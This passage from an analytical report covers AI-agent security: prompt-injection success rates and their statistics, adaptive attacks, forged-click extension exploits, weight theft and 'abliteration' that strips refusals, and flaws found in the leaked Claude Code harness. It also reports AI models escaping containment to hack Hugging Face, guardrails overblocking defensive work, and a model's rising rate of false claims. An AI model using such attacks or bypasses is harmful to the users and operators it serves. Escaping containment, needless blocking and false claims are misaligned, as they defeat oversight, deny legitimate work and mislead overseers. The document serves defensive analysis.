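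The formula overshoots because attempts aren't independent. Some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, and an attacker who has failed 100 times is probably facing a hard one. The desktop results for Opus 5 are the clearest example. The attacker succeeded in 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%). If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the attacker would have broken about 9 of the 14 scenarios at least once. Instead, all 15 successes came in a single scenario, where the attacker succeeded in 7.5% of attempts.

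This happens whenever scenarios differ. If scenario i has its own success probability pᵢ, the expected scenario-level rate is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. That average can't exceed the formula's result for the average p, because extra attempts add almost nothing in a scenario that is already nearly certain to break. An attacker who learns from earlier attempts has the opposite effect, since later attempts are more likely to succeed. In these tests, the differences between scenarios evidently had the larger effect.

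The average of 0.54% can be a poor guide for a company that runs just one agent. If its support agent resembles the one weak desktop scenario, a fraudster would have a 7.5% chance of success with each email and about a 54% chance of succeeding at least once in ten emails. If the agent resembles one of the other 13 scenarios, the fraudster might send 200 emails without success. The company can find out which case applies only by testing its own agent.

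### What zero successes can establish

With auto mode on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios, but the true success rate could still be above zero. If attacks succeed in each scenario with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of no successes in 129 scenarios is (1 − p)¹²⁹, which equals 0.05 when p ≈ 0.023. A true rate above 2.3% would therefore have produced this result less than one time in 20, which makes 2.3% the 95% upper bound.

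It is safer to base the bound on scenarios than on individual attempts. Each scenario allowed 10 attempts, so counting all 1,290 attempts would give a bound of about 0.23%, but only if attempts within a scenario were independent. The other results make that unlikely. Without safeguards, about 48 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in the browser, and they were concentrated in 11 scenarios. If attempts were independent, that many successes would have been spread across about 40 scenarios.

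Opus 4.8 with auto mode had one success in the same 1,290 attempts. The newer model had none, but that difference is too small to show that it is safer once auto mode is on. The bound also applies only to scenarios like the ones tested, so it doesn't cover kinds of attack that nobody has yet thought to include.

### Attackers who see the defence first

Anthropic warns in the card that fixed sets of attacks can give a false sense of security, and cites Nasr and colleagues (2025), *The Attacker Moves Second*. That paper tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which were originally reported to keep attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues designed their attacks after seeing each defence. Each automated method repeatedly proposed an attack, ran it against the defended model, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. People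 also searched for attacks by hand. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

This doesn't mean that 90% of attacks would get past auto mode, because Nasr and colleagues mostly tested single defences, whereas auto mode checks both what comes in and what goes out. Some of their methods also required access to a model's internals, which no outsider has for Claude. Developers also now train their models against attackers that adapt. OpenAI reports that this training reduced the success rate of its own indirect attacks from 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% against GPT-6 Astra. The paper does establish that a rate near zero is weak evidence that a defence works if the attackers never had a chance to adapt their attacks to it. Anthropic's browser testers refined their attacks against the model, but the card doesn't report that they tuned those attacks to get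 past auto mode.

Test sets also become outdated. On the 1,130 Gray Swan attacks in Anthropic's card, GPT-5.6 Sol had a hijacking rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts. On the larger set of 1,810 attacks in OpenAI's card, which adds some from April, the same model's rate was 27.0%. Differences in set-up may explain part of the increase, but newer attacks would also be expected to raise the rate. GPT-6 Astra's rate on the larger set is 8.5% with safeguards on. Comparing that with Opus 5's 2.0% on the older set would be unfair to Astra.

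*FrontierBreach*, from the security company PromptArmor, goes further in replacing old attacks. The company planted attacks in long professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and modelled them on ones its researchers had found in the real world. The attacks succeeded in 10.0% of cases against Opus 5, with a margin of error of 4.2 points, and at the same rate against the newer Claude Fable 5.2. Across all the models, rates ranged from 2.4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4% for xAI's Grok 4.5, with GPT-6 Astra at 7.6%. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in finding that they work. Still, the result for Opus 5 is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model is almost immune to hijacking.

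Test designers can also choose how hard to make a test. OpenAI placed a simulated message board where a browsing agent would find it, filled it with instructions such as to disclose private information, and revised the test until it produced bad behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time. Astra never did, although it interacted with the board in 27% of runs.

### Is injection solved in the browser?

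The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* (2026) draws its hopeful conclusion from zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios, while noting that the result depends on auto mode. There is a good case for that conclusion, since 31.5% of attempts in the same test had succeeded against Opus 4.8 without safeguards. Anthropic also lets its test attackers optimise against the scenarios and try many times. Real attackers usually lack these advantages, because they normally don't know how the target has set up its agent and each failed attempt adds to the risk of detection.

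But repetition doesn't always carry that risk. Anthropic points out that text planted on a public web page can reach every agent that reads the page, without the attacker choosing a target. If 10,000 agents read it and it works on 0.2% of them, the attacker has hijacked 20 agents with only one attempt on each.

Such a test would also miss some attacks. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams published successful attacks on AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. One exploited an agent's memory, and another used the malicious browser extension that could impersonate Claude's user. Claude's extension waited for a click before starting any of nine built-in tasks but didn't check that a person had clicked, so the malicious extension could forge the click with six lines of code. If the user had let Claude act without asking, Claude would then silently read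 their Gmail. The forged click contains no planted text for a probe to find. These were demonstrations by researchers, so they don't show how often criminals succeed.

The evidence suggests that the attacks testers had in mid-2026 almost never worked on Anthropic's browser agent with all its safeguards on. That is a large improvement in a short time, but it could shrink as soon as someone finds a new attack method, so it seems too strong to call hijacking solved, even for the browser.

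The support company can't rely on the browser result, because its agent is a rented model running in the company's own harness, without auto mode. Gray Swan's figures are a closer guide, since they cover tool use and the Claude models were tested without added safeguards. A fraudster could send 15 emails in an afternoon. Those 15 attempts might have about a 2% chance of getting a false refund if the company rents Opus 5, and a 44% chance if it rents GPT-5.6 Luna. With either model, each refund is capped at $200.

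## Theft of model weights

Stealing a model's weights means copying the weight file without the owner's permission. The original stays in place and the model keeps working, so the owner may not notice. If someone copied the weights of the model that the support company rents, the company's agent would go on answering emails and issuing refunds.

Even an owner who detects a break-in may not know for weeks what the intruder copied. Fireworks AI, which runs models for other businesses, discovered on October 6, 2026 that someone was misusing its internal credentials. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), the company first announced that it had no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' models. On November 9 it reported that the attacker had reached incomplete model weights in a limited set of accounts.

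The weights of the most advanced models take up terabytes. RAND (2024), a US research organization, assumes that this size makes copying them easier to spot or prevent.

### What the thief needs and what the copy provides

According to RAND, a thief who has the file also needs the model's architecture, meaning the structure the weights fit into, and enough computing power to run the model. The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights. This list seems slightly incomplete, because a file of several terabytes doesn't fit in the memory of a single AI chip. The thief also needs software that splits the model across many chips, and engineers who can get it working.

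Running a model costs far less than creating one. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens, or about 750 words. At that price, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. The most powerful models now require billions of dollars of investment, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), and a thief could acquire many of their capabilities without that investment.

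Theft would be especially useful to a developer that has good engineers but too few chips for training. In July 2026, Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reported leaked remarks by Liang Wenfeng, chief executive of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. He said he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), but Huawei could supply only 16,000. Liang was explaining what holds China back and did not propose theft, but his figures give an idea of how many training chips a developer could do without if it stole a model. A chip shortage would still limit how many people could use the stolen copy.

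The thief can also modify the stolen model. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, but anyone who has the weights can train a model to stop refusing. A quicker method, "abliteration", suppresses the internal pattern behind refusals. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes it as a way to remove a model's safety constraints.

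Some safeguards are programs separate from the weights that check requests and answers, and a thief would not run them. A model can run without them even on a developer's own systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that one of Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos Preview, was available for about two weeks on a contractor platform without the filters that block dangerous biological content.

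The developer also can't monitor a stolen copy running on someone else's machines. Anthropic found that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and it banned their accounts. CBS News points out that Anthropic could do this partly because it oversees the systems on which Claude runs.

The owner also cannot recall stolen weights. In the Mythos Preview case, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key and used the model outside their assigned work. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and that nobody took model weights. If the contractors had taken the weights, cancelling a key would not have stopped them from using the model. Even if the police seized some of the thief's computers, the owner could never be sure that no other copies existed.

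Unless the thief can improve it, the stolen copy falls behind as the owner trains better models.

### Why stolen weights carry no authority

It would be natural to assume that someone who has stolen a model can control the agents that use it. The argument against this is short:

1. Credentials and tool permissions sit outside the weights.
2. A stolen copy runs on the thief's machines.
3. So the copy cannot read the company's mail or issue its refunds.

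Suppose the thief tells the copy to refund $190 for the headphones. The model may well write a correct call to the refund tool, but the call is only text, and the thief's harness has no connection to the company's payment system. If the thief tries to connect the two, the payment system will reject the call because it lacks a credential. The fraudster with only an email address is better placed to get the money, although the thief could use the copy to work out what a fraudulent email should say.

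The first premise can fail if the model has memorized a secret. Language models can reproduce some of their training data word for word, and programmers sometimes publish working keys in their code by mistake. A model trained on such code might encode a working key in its weights. A thief could then prompt the stolen copy as many times as needed to extract the key, with no provider monitoring the prompts, and would gain authority over someone's account.

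This exception matters less for keys than for personal details. A key's owner can cancel it, and the stolen copy won't contain the replacement. The thief also has to tell real keys from ones the model has made up. The support agent's payment key is unlikely to be in the weights, since the developer would have had to train the model on the company's private records. But if a company trains its own model on its customers' emails, the stolen weights could reveal personal details without any access to the mailbox, and details such as home addresses can't be cancelled.

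It would be more accurate to say that weights carry no authority beyond that of any working credentials they have memorized. A thief may of course steal credentials in the same break-in. The Fireworks attacker reached customers' secrets and datasets as well as the incomplete weights, and the later damage that David describes came through credentials. Uber said that an attacker used its vendor's valid credentials to read driver's license data. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, said that a key it had issued to Fireworks opened a store of records from coding agents. Credentials in those records led to a tampered extension, which Cursor's marketplace cache served for about 11 hours. Neither attack required the weights. (No public statement confirms that a single intrusion was behind all these incidents.)

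The second premise fails if an intruder changes the weights in place instead of copying them, because the intruder can then influence the agent without stealing anything. Suppose someone gets into the developer's servers and retrains the model to approve any refund request that contains a certain phrase. The support company's harness would pass the altered model's refund calls to the payment system with the company's own credential.

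Tampering with a model's weights would be a very serious attack, but it is a breach of integrity, not a theft. RAND's study excludes model integrity for a similar reason. The two attacks also call for different defences. A developer can detect altered weights by comparing the file's fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents, with the fingerprint of the original. Copying a file doesn't change its fingerprint, so this check can't detect theft.

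Nobody needs to steal a model that anyone may download, but tampering with it could harm everyone who downloads it afterwards. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of containment during an internal evaluation and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts public models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models.

### RAND's estimates of who could steal weights

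*Securing AI Model Weights*, published by RAND in May 2024, provides the usual framework for discussing weight theft. The report draws on academic papers, security reports, news coverage of past attacks and interviews with 32 experts. Those interviewed were 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, six government security specialists, six experts from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers and two insider-threat specialists.

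From this they compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights. They included a vector if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully against a real system, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to nonpublic cases.

The vectors fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorized code
- compromising existing credentials, for example by tricking staff
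- undermining the access control system itself
- bypassing the main security system, for example by finding a less secure copy
- attacks specific to AI
- unusual routes to data or networks, such as wiretaps
- physical access, which ranges from planting a device to a military takeover
- supply chain attacks, through equipment, code or vendors
- human intelligence, such as bribing an employee or placing a spy

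This list has little in common with the attacks on the support agent. It includes prompts that make a system run code, but RAND leaves out other kinds of prompt injection because it considers them less likely to help a thief reach the weights. Two of the AI-specific vectors reproduce a model from its answers, without access to the weights file. RAND's follow-up study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, covers research know-how, which can't be isolated in one file.

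RAND also sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they could devote to one operation. The experts estimated each class's chance of succeeding with each vector in a single operation. The last two columns of the table give these estimates for two of the 38 vectors.

| Class of attacker | People and time | Budget | Exploits a flaw in the software that trains or runs models | Reaches a less secure copy of sensitive data |
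|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 | Up to 20% | 20–40% |
| Professional opportunist | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | 20–40% | 20–40% |
| Crime syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million | 60–80% | 40–60% |
| Major state, standard operation | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Leading state, top priority | 1,000 people, years | Up to $1 billion | Over 80% | Over 80% |

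(The figures for people and budget in the third row describe a syndicate. An insider usually has far less of both, but starts with access to the company's systems.)

Across all 38 vectors, an amateur gets the lowest score on 28 and never does better than 40–60%. A leading state gets the highest score on 20. Nine vectors have the lowest score for everyone except states, including armed break-ins and getting a spy hired. (RAND itself puts the number at eight in one passage and about a dozen in another.)

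These estimates assume that the victim is an average technology company with basic security, and a frontier developer should be harder to steal from. They also count an operation as successful if it gets the attacker closer to the weights, even if it doesn't get them out. If a theft took three independent steps of this kind, an amateur with a 20% chance at each step would complete all three less than 1% of the time, while a state with an 80% chance would do so about half the time. This calculation is simplified, because in a real operation one successful step can make the next one easier, and an attacker who fails by one route can try another.

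The estimates are rough summaries of expert opinion. The experts agreed much more about amateurs and criminals than about states, so the figures for states, the most dangerous attackers, are the least certain.

The figures also date from 2024, and RAND said the software-flaw vector could change very rapidly, which it probably has. If OpenAI's models could hack into Hugging Face during a test, an amateur with a capable agent may now be able to carry out attacks that RAND's experts expected only from professionals.

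### Theft and open release

Some developers publish their weights. Anyone who downloads them can do almost everything a thief could, including running the model privately, retraining it and removing its refusals. The developer can't monitor how the model is used or take it back. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on such a model are effectively meaningless. RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies of a model once its weights are public.

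Theft and open release lead to a similar loss of control over a model, but one reason to worry more about theft is that the developer hasn't chosen it. A developer considering open release can test the model first and keep it private if the results are alarming. A thief can take a model that the developer has decided is too dangerous to publish or hasn't finished testing.

The other reason is that publication also helps defenders. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders need models as capable as their attackers'. Hugging Face's experience supports this argument. CBS News reports that when Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's models, the guardrails on closed models such as Claude Opus misclassified its work as an attack and blocked it, so it used open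 models instead. Defenders get no such benefit from a secret theft, and they may not even know that they should prepare.

Open release is worse than theft in one respect, though, because anyone who wants the model can get it, while a state that has stolen a model may guard it carefully. Transformer raises this concern about Chinese developers' open releases, saying they could spread dangerous capabilities to non-state groups.

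Open models also limit the gain from theft, since a thief gains only what the stolen model can do and freely available models can't. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, says that its open model Kimi K3 trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall but did better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. Someone who wanted a model for that purpose would have had little reason to steal either of those two. Stolen weights are therefore worth most while the owner is well ahead of the open models, and they lose much of their value when an equally good open model appears.

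### Leaks and thefts so far

Model weights have leaked before, though from models far less capable than today's. In early 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and by March copies were circulating on the open internet. The leak probably didn't require a break-in, since anyone with an approved copy could pass it on. In January 2024 the chief executive of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed the leak of a model whose performance was close to GPT-4's. RAND cites both cases and concludes that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly.

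As of early December 2026, no frontier developer appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of its weights. On December 4, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were vulnerable to state-backed hackers and that both were at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels. According to Daily Sabah's summary, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the report describes theft as a danger, not as something that has happened.

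The Fireworks breach is the closest recent case. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) confirms that it affected "incomplete models" belonging to a limited set of accounts. But Fireworks hosts models and doesn't develop frontier ones, and it is unclear whether anyone could run the files the attacker accessed. Because Fireworks sells access to open models, some of the files may have been customized versions of models that anyone can download.

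The lack of a confirmed theft is stronger evidence against theft by criminals than against theft by states. A criminal who stole a frontier model would probably try to sell or post it, and someone would likely notice, but a state could use the model in secret for years. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public.

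## Theft of source code and know-how

A thief who copies only a developer's source code can't run the developer's model, because the code doesn't contain the trained weights. The thief's options depend on what was stolen. "The code" can mean the harness of a finished agent, the programs that train and run models, or the ideas those programs implement.

### Three things called "the code"

A stolen harness is easy to use, because the thief can connect it to an open or rented model, but how much the thief gains is less clear. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven harnesses, nearly all for coding agents. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has a core of about 100 lines, and its makers report that it solves more than 74% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real programming tasks. Anthropic reports 72.7% for its coding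 agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI reports 69.1% for Codex, which has about 1.1 million lines.

The figures suggest that nobody needs to steal a harness to get a capable agent, but they don't show which harness is best, because these agents used different models. Most of the code in the large harnesses deals with safety, the user interface and extensions. A competitor who wants to sell an agent needs all of that and could save a lot of work by copying it. A fraudster might instead want the code to study the rules that the agent enforces.

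Training code turns data and computing power into weights, and serving code runs the finished weights for customers. Someone without chips could do little with either. Someone with a large cluster of chips could use stolen training code to build their own models. Serving code would be most useful to someone who had also stolen the weights.

RAND uses the term "algorithmic insights" for techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. An insight may be a new model architecture, a better way to clean training data or a trick for writing prompts. RAND also includes techniques for building harnesses, so insights overlap with source code. For example, the code that manages an agent's memory is a set of files, but an engineer who has read it can remember the design and rebuild it without copying any code.

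### The Claude Code leak

Claude Code runs on a programmer's own computer, where it edits files and runs commands. On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally included a source map when it released version 2.1.88 on npm, a public registry from which programmers download software. Companies usually publish such programs in "minified" form, with the comments removed and the names shortened, which leaves code that computers can run but people struggle to read. A source map is a debugging file that links the minified code back to the original.

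Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, noticed the file and posted a link to the code on X. Within hours, people had copied the code across GitHub. It came to about 512,000 lines in 1,906 files, according to VentureBeat. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said the leak exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. The leak didn't include any model weights. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, reports that an early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025.

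This was a leak, since nobody broke in, but everyone who downloaded the code got what a thief would have taken. Anthropic was fortunate that the code contained no working keys, because anyone who finds a working key in leaked code can use the access it grants. VentureBeat reports that the security firm GitGuardian counted 24,008 secrets in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, of which 2,117 were still valid.

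The code showed how Claude Code decides which commands to run. Users can write rules that allow a command, deny it or make the agent ask first. About 2,500 lines of the harness check shell commands, and each command goes through 23 checks in sequence. The code also showed how the harness shortens long conversations. An analyst at the security company Straiker described how an instruction planted in a project file might survive this shortening and then look like the user's own request.

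Competitors had more to learn from the design of the agent's memory. VentureBeat (2026), reporting on the day of the leak, describes a short index that always stays in the model's context and points to longer files, which the agent opens only when it needs them. The harness instructs the model to treat its memory as a hint and check it against the code. The leak also revealed unfinished work, including a mode in which the agent keeps running in the background while the user is away. Comments in the code included test results for an unreleased model, whose rate of false claims had risen from 16.7% in one version to 29–30% in a later one.

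Anthropic tried to contain the leak by sending a copyright notice to GitHub, which briefly took down more than 8,000 copies and adaptations. Anthropic told VentureBeat that it had meant to target one repository and its copies, and it withdrew the rest of the notice. By then programmers were using AI tools to rewrite the program in other languages. Shrivastava reports in *Anthropic leaks source code for Claude Code again* that one developer rebuilt the core architecture in Python overnight and published it as "claw-code". Whether such a rewrite infringes copyright is unsettled.

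Leaked code is as hard to take back as leaked weights, but it goes out of date. When Barbaste and colleagues studied Claude Code in July, the March snapshot was still the newest source code they could get, while Anthropic was shipping version 2.1.206.

It is also hard to tell how much competitors gained. Barbaste and colleagues examined eight of the harnesses in April, and three months later several had become more like Claude Code. Codex now used the same names as Claude Code for its hooks, the points at which users can attach their own scripts. Codex and another harness, Hermes, had also started leaving most tool descriptions out of the prompt until the model searches for them. But users of Claude Code can see the hook names without the source, and Barbaste and colleagues describe the new tool searches as independent implementations, so some of this copying would probably have happened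 without access to the source.

### Flaws found by reading the code

Security researchers soon found flaws in the leaked code. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* (2026) describes one. Anthropic's engineers had limited how much of a very long command the harness would analyse, to keep the program responsive. Past that limit, the harness skipped the user's deny rules and prompted the user to approve the command. A user who had banned a program could therefore approve it without learning that the ban applied. An attacker could exploit this bug through prompt injection, by planting instructions in a project that the victim downloads.

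Adversa AI, the security firm that found the flaw, describes it in *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* (2026). The report gives line numbers, cites an internal ticket and quotes a programmer's comment, so the firm's researchers had evidently read the source code. They also found that Anthropic had written a newer version of the check that applied deny rules correctly, but had not enabled it in the public release. Anthropic appears to have fixed the flaw by April 4.

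The leak also led to the discovery of three more flaws, according to Phoenix Security's *Claude Code leak to vulnerability* (2026). The company began its analysis the same evening, used AI models to help narrow down more than 100 possible problems flagged by its software, and reported three to Anthropic within hours. Each could let an attacker run commands on the user's machine, two through control of certain settings and the third through a file with a malicious name.

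Anthropic didn't accept that these were all vulnerabilities. It closed two of the reports as "Informative", arguing in one case that an attacker who can change the setting must already be able to run code, and in the other that the feature works as designed. *CVE-2026-35022* (2026), OSV's public record for the second, rates it critical, at 9.3 out of 10. Adversa AI and Phoenix Security both sell security services and have reason to make their findings sound alarming. Neither reports that criminals used the flaws against real users.

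### Did secrecy protect the users?

VentureBeat's first-day report warned that the leak had put users of Claude Code at greater risk. The reasoning can be set out in three steps:

1. The leak let attackers learn the rules that decide what Claude Code may do.
2. Rules are easier to evade once an attacker knows them.
3. So the secrecy of the code had been protecting users.

Attackers learned a lot from the leak, but the code was never fully secret. Anyone could install Claude Code and test how it responded, and the installed program, though minified, contained readable text such as prompts and messages. Researchers had also found serious flaws before the leak. OSV's *GHSA-mhg7-666j-cqg4* (2026), published on February 6, describes one that let attackers bypass Claude Code's restrictions on writing files. *Anthropic Leaks Claude Code, a Literal Blueprint for AI Coding Agents* (Noles, 2026) mentions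 others that the security firm Check Point disclosed the same month.

The claim that known rules are easier to evade conflicts with a principle that the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883. (Adversa AI, which cites the principle against Anthropic, dates it to 1898.) Writing about military ciphers, Kerckhoffs held that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can quickly change a captured key, but replacing an entire method of encryption takes far longer.

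Suppose a fraudster gets the support company's harness code. The fraudster learns that refunds can't exceed $200 and that the agent can issue only 50 a day, but this doesn't make either limit easier to get around. If the harness checks each lost-parcel claim against the courier's record, knowing about the check doesn't change the record. The payment key isn't in the code, and the company could replace it if it were. These controls satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle because they don't depend on the code staying secret.

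Some rules work only while few people know about them. A company might instruct its model to accept a claim of damage without a photograph if the order cost less than $60. A fraudster who has read this instruction will buy things for $59 and report them broken. The company could demand a photograph every time, but that would inconvenience honest customers, so it might reasonably keep the rule and accept some fraud.

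The model itself is also hard to fit into Kerckhoffs's scheme. Some emails can fool it, and a fraudster who has the company's exact instructions can rent the same model and practise on a private copy of the agent. Knowing the harness would then make the real attack more likely to succeed, even if the harness code had no flaws.

Only some rules become easier to evade when people know them. The flaw in Claude Code's deny rules is hard to classify this way. A deny rule should work no matter who knows about it, and this one failed because of a programming mistake. Secrecy didn't correct the mistake, but it probably kept some people from noticing it.

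### Codex, whose code was public from the start

OpenAI published the code of its Codex command-line agent. Noles reports that Codex launched in 2025 as a "lightweight open-source coding agent", under a licence that lets anyone copy and modify the code. An attacker can therefore read Codex's rules on GitHub.

Much of Codex's protection doesn't depend on hiding those rules. Barbaste and colleagues consider its sandbox the most serious investment of its kind among the harnesses they studied. In a sandbox, the operating system limits which files a command can change and whether it can use the network. Someone who has read the sandbox's code still can't write to a forbidden file unless they find a flaw in the sandbox or the operating system. Claude Code could use a similar sandbox, but users had to turn it on.

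Codex shows that a major developer can offer a coding agent commercially without relying on a secret harness. Publishing the harness did not expose OpenAI's models. The comparison doesn't establish that Codex is safer than Claude Code, because Barbaste and colleagues described how the harnesses work and did not test them against attackers.

Noles suggests that a company that opens its harness is relying on its model, speed and distribution, while one that keeps its harness closed considers the harness itself valuable. Google developed its Gemini command-line agent in the open, then announced in May 2026 that a closed program would succeed it. Commercial motives can explain such decisions, so a closed harness isn't evidence that its developer depends on secrecy for security.

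### What secrecy can still buy

Defenders of secrecy can reply that Kerckhoffs's principle describes how a well-designed system should behave, but real programs always contain unfixed flaws. If attackers take longer to find a flaw, the developer has more time to find it first. VentureBeat similarly observes that readable source spares attackers the research they would otherwise need to do. In the few days between the leak and the fix to Claude Code's deny rules, anyone who read the right file could have found the same flaw that Adversa AI found.

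This seems right, but secrecy delays attackers for less and less time. Phoenix Security used AI models to go from half a million lines of unfamiliar code to three working demonstrations within hours. The same tools can help attackers understand minified code.

Secrecy also delays people who would report a flaw instead of exploiting it. Anthropic had a correct version of the deny-rule check but hadn't shipped it, and outside attention probably sped up the fix. A company has good reason to keep its harness private while it looks for flaws, but it should choose its controls on the assumption that the code will leak, since Anthropic's leaked twice in 14 months without anyone attacking the company.

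Melissa Bischoping of the security company Tanium told SecurityWeek that criminals could use the leaked code to build convincing imitations of Claude Code that steal credentials. Better code wouldn't have prevented this danger, because someone who installs an imitation never runs Anthropic's checks.

### Know-how that fits in a conversation

Algorithmic insights can be far more valuable than a harness, and a thief may not need to copy a file to get them. In 2026, RAND published a study of how to protect these insights, as a companion to its work on weights. RAND consulted 20 experts in AI research, safety, hardware and software security through a workshop in May 2025 and follow-up interviews. From their answers and a literature review, it compiled 44 ways an attacker might acquire an insight.

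The study contrasts insights with weights on several points:

| | Stolen weights | Stolen insight |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A discrete file that the owner can keep on a few servers | Code, documents, messages and people's memories |
| Immediate use | The thief can run the model and retrain it | None, until the thief applies the insight to a model |
| Useful life | Tied to one model | Possibly several generations of models |
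| What the thief still needs | Computers to run the model | For a training method, enough chips, data and skilled staff to train one |
| How it can get out | Someone copies a very large file | Someone copies code, photographs a screen or talks at a party |

RAND illustrates the difference with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers. Someone who stole the method before it was published could have used it to improve every language model they trained afterwards, though the theft would not have given them a model to run.

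The potential gain is large. RAND cites an estimate that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. If the original requirement is C₀, the requirement after t months is

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/8).

After two years of algorithmic progress, achieving the same result takes an eighth of the original computing power. DeepSeek's chief executive said that he needed 200,000 chips and could get 16,000, which is too few by a factor of 12.5. At this rate, about 29 months of algorithmic progress would make up the difference. A developer with that shortage could in principle close the gap by stealing 29 months' worth of insights it didn't already have. In practice, a competent developer would already know many of the insights from such a period through published research or its own work, and couldn't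 expect to steal all the rest.

An insight may also lose its value quickly, because someone else may discover it independently or replace it with something better. A thief without chips, data and skilled researchers can do little with a recipe for training a frontier model except sell it. RAND notes that this applies less to techniques used after training, such as prompting methods and harness designs. These take few resources to apply, and a small team could use them to improve an open model. The leaked Claude Code harness, for example, can be used without a training cluster.

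A thief who steals a model's weights may also get part of the know-how behind it, because the weights can reveal some of the methods used to build it, such as details of its architecture.

### How know-how escapes

Most of RAND's 44 attack vectors carry over from its study of weights, but six are new: drawing insights out of staff in conversation, exploiting former employees, surveillance from outside the building, surveillance from inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, and poisoning training data so that a model later discloses what it knows. Several of these would be nearly useless for stealing terabytes of weights, but a few sentences overheard on a train could convey an important idea.

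The experts were most worried about human sources, including employees who accidentally give something away. They judged several attacks feasible even for amateurs, such as tricking staff and using exposed credentials. They rated each attack only as feasible or not, and RAND converted their combined answers to a five-point scale. A high score therefore reflects agreement that an attack could work, not a high probability of success.

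RAND concludes that an organization has to limit how many people know each of its insights, an approach called compartmentalization, because locking up one file can't protect them. OpenAI's practices show why this is difficult. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, and anyone with access could see the details of many unrelated projects. The repository's size may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search it. In July 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached the repository. OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere, and that the repository contains neither its weights nor critical details of its models.

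The evidence of stolen know-how is firmer than the evidence of stolen frontier weights. In January 2026 a US jury convicted a former Google employee who had been arrested on charges of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. In 2023 an outsider got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details about GPT-4. In October 2026 US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The engineer has not been convicted, and The Indian Express doesn't report that any technical secrets got out. Still, a hidden recorder would be better suited to stealing ideas than weights.

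An owner that discovers a theft may still be unable to show that a competitor used what was taken. Mondaq's *The Black Box Problem In AI Trade Secret Litigation* discusses this problem in xAI's case against OpenAI. The judge dismissed xAI's claims because it had not connected OpenAI's own conduct to the alleged taking of secrets by former xAI employees, so the court never had to decide how to prove use. Copying ordinary software can leave visible traces, and in an earlier case Autodesk pointed out that a rival's product had the same oddities and bugs as its own. A training method leaves no such obvious marks on a finished model, and even the model's developers can't fully trace how it arrives at its answers.

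## Copying a model through its answers, and using it with a stolen key

An attacker can get much of the benefit of a model without taking its weight file. One way is distillation, or training another model on the target's answers. Another is to use the original model through someone else's key or server. People often describe both as theft. In April 2026, a committee of the US House of Representatives advanced a bill against distillation called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. LawAI, a legal research group, points out that discussions of distillation often assume it is theft.

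### How distillation works

Distillation involves a capable "teacher" model and a "student" that learns from it. The attacker sends the teacher many prompts, chosen to draw out skills the student lacks, and saves the answers. The attacker then trains the student to make those answers more probable. If x is a prompt and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the teacher's answer, training adjusts the student's weights θ to reduce

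L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

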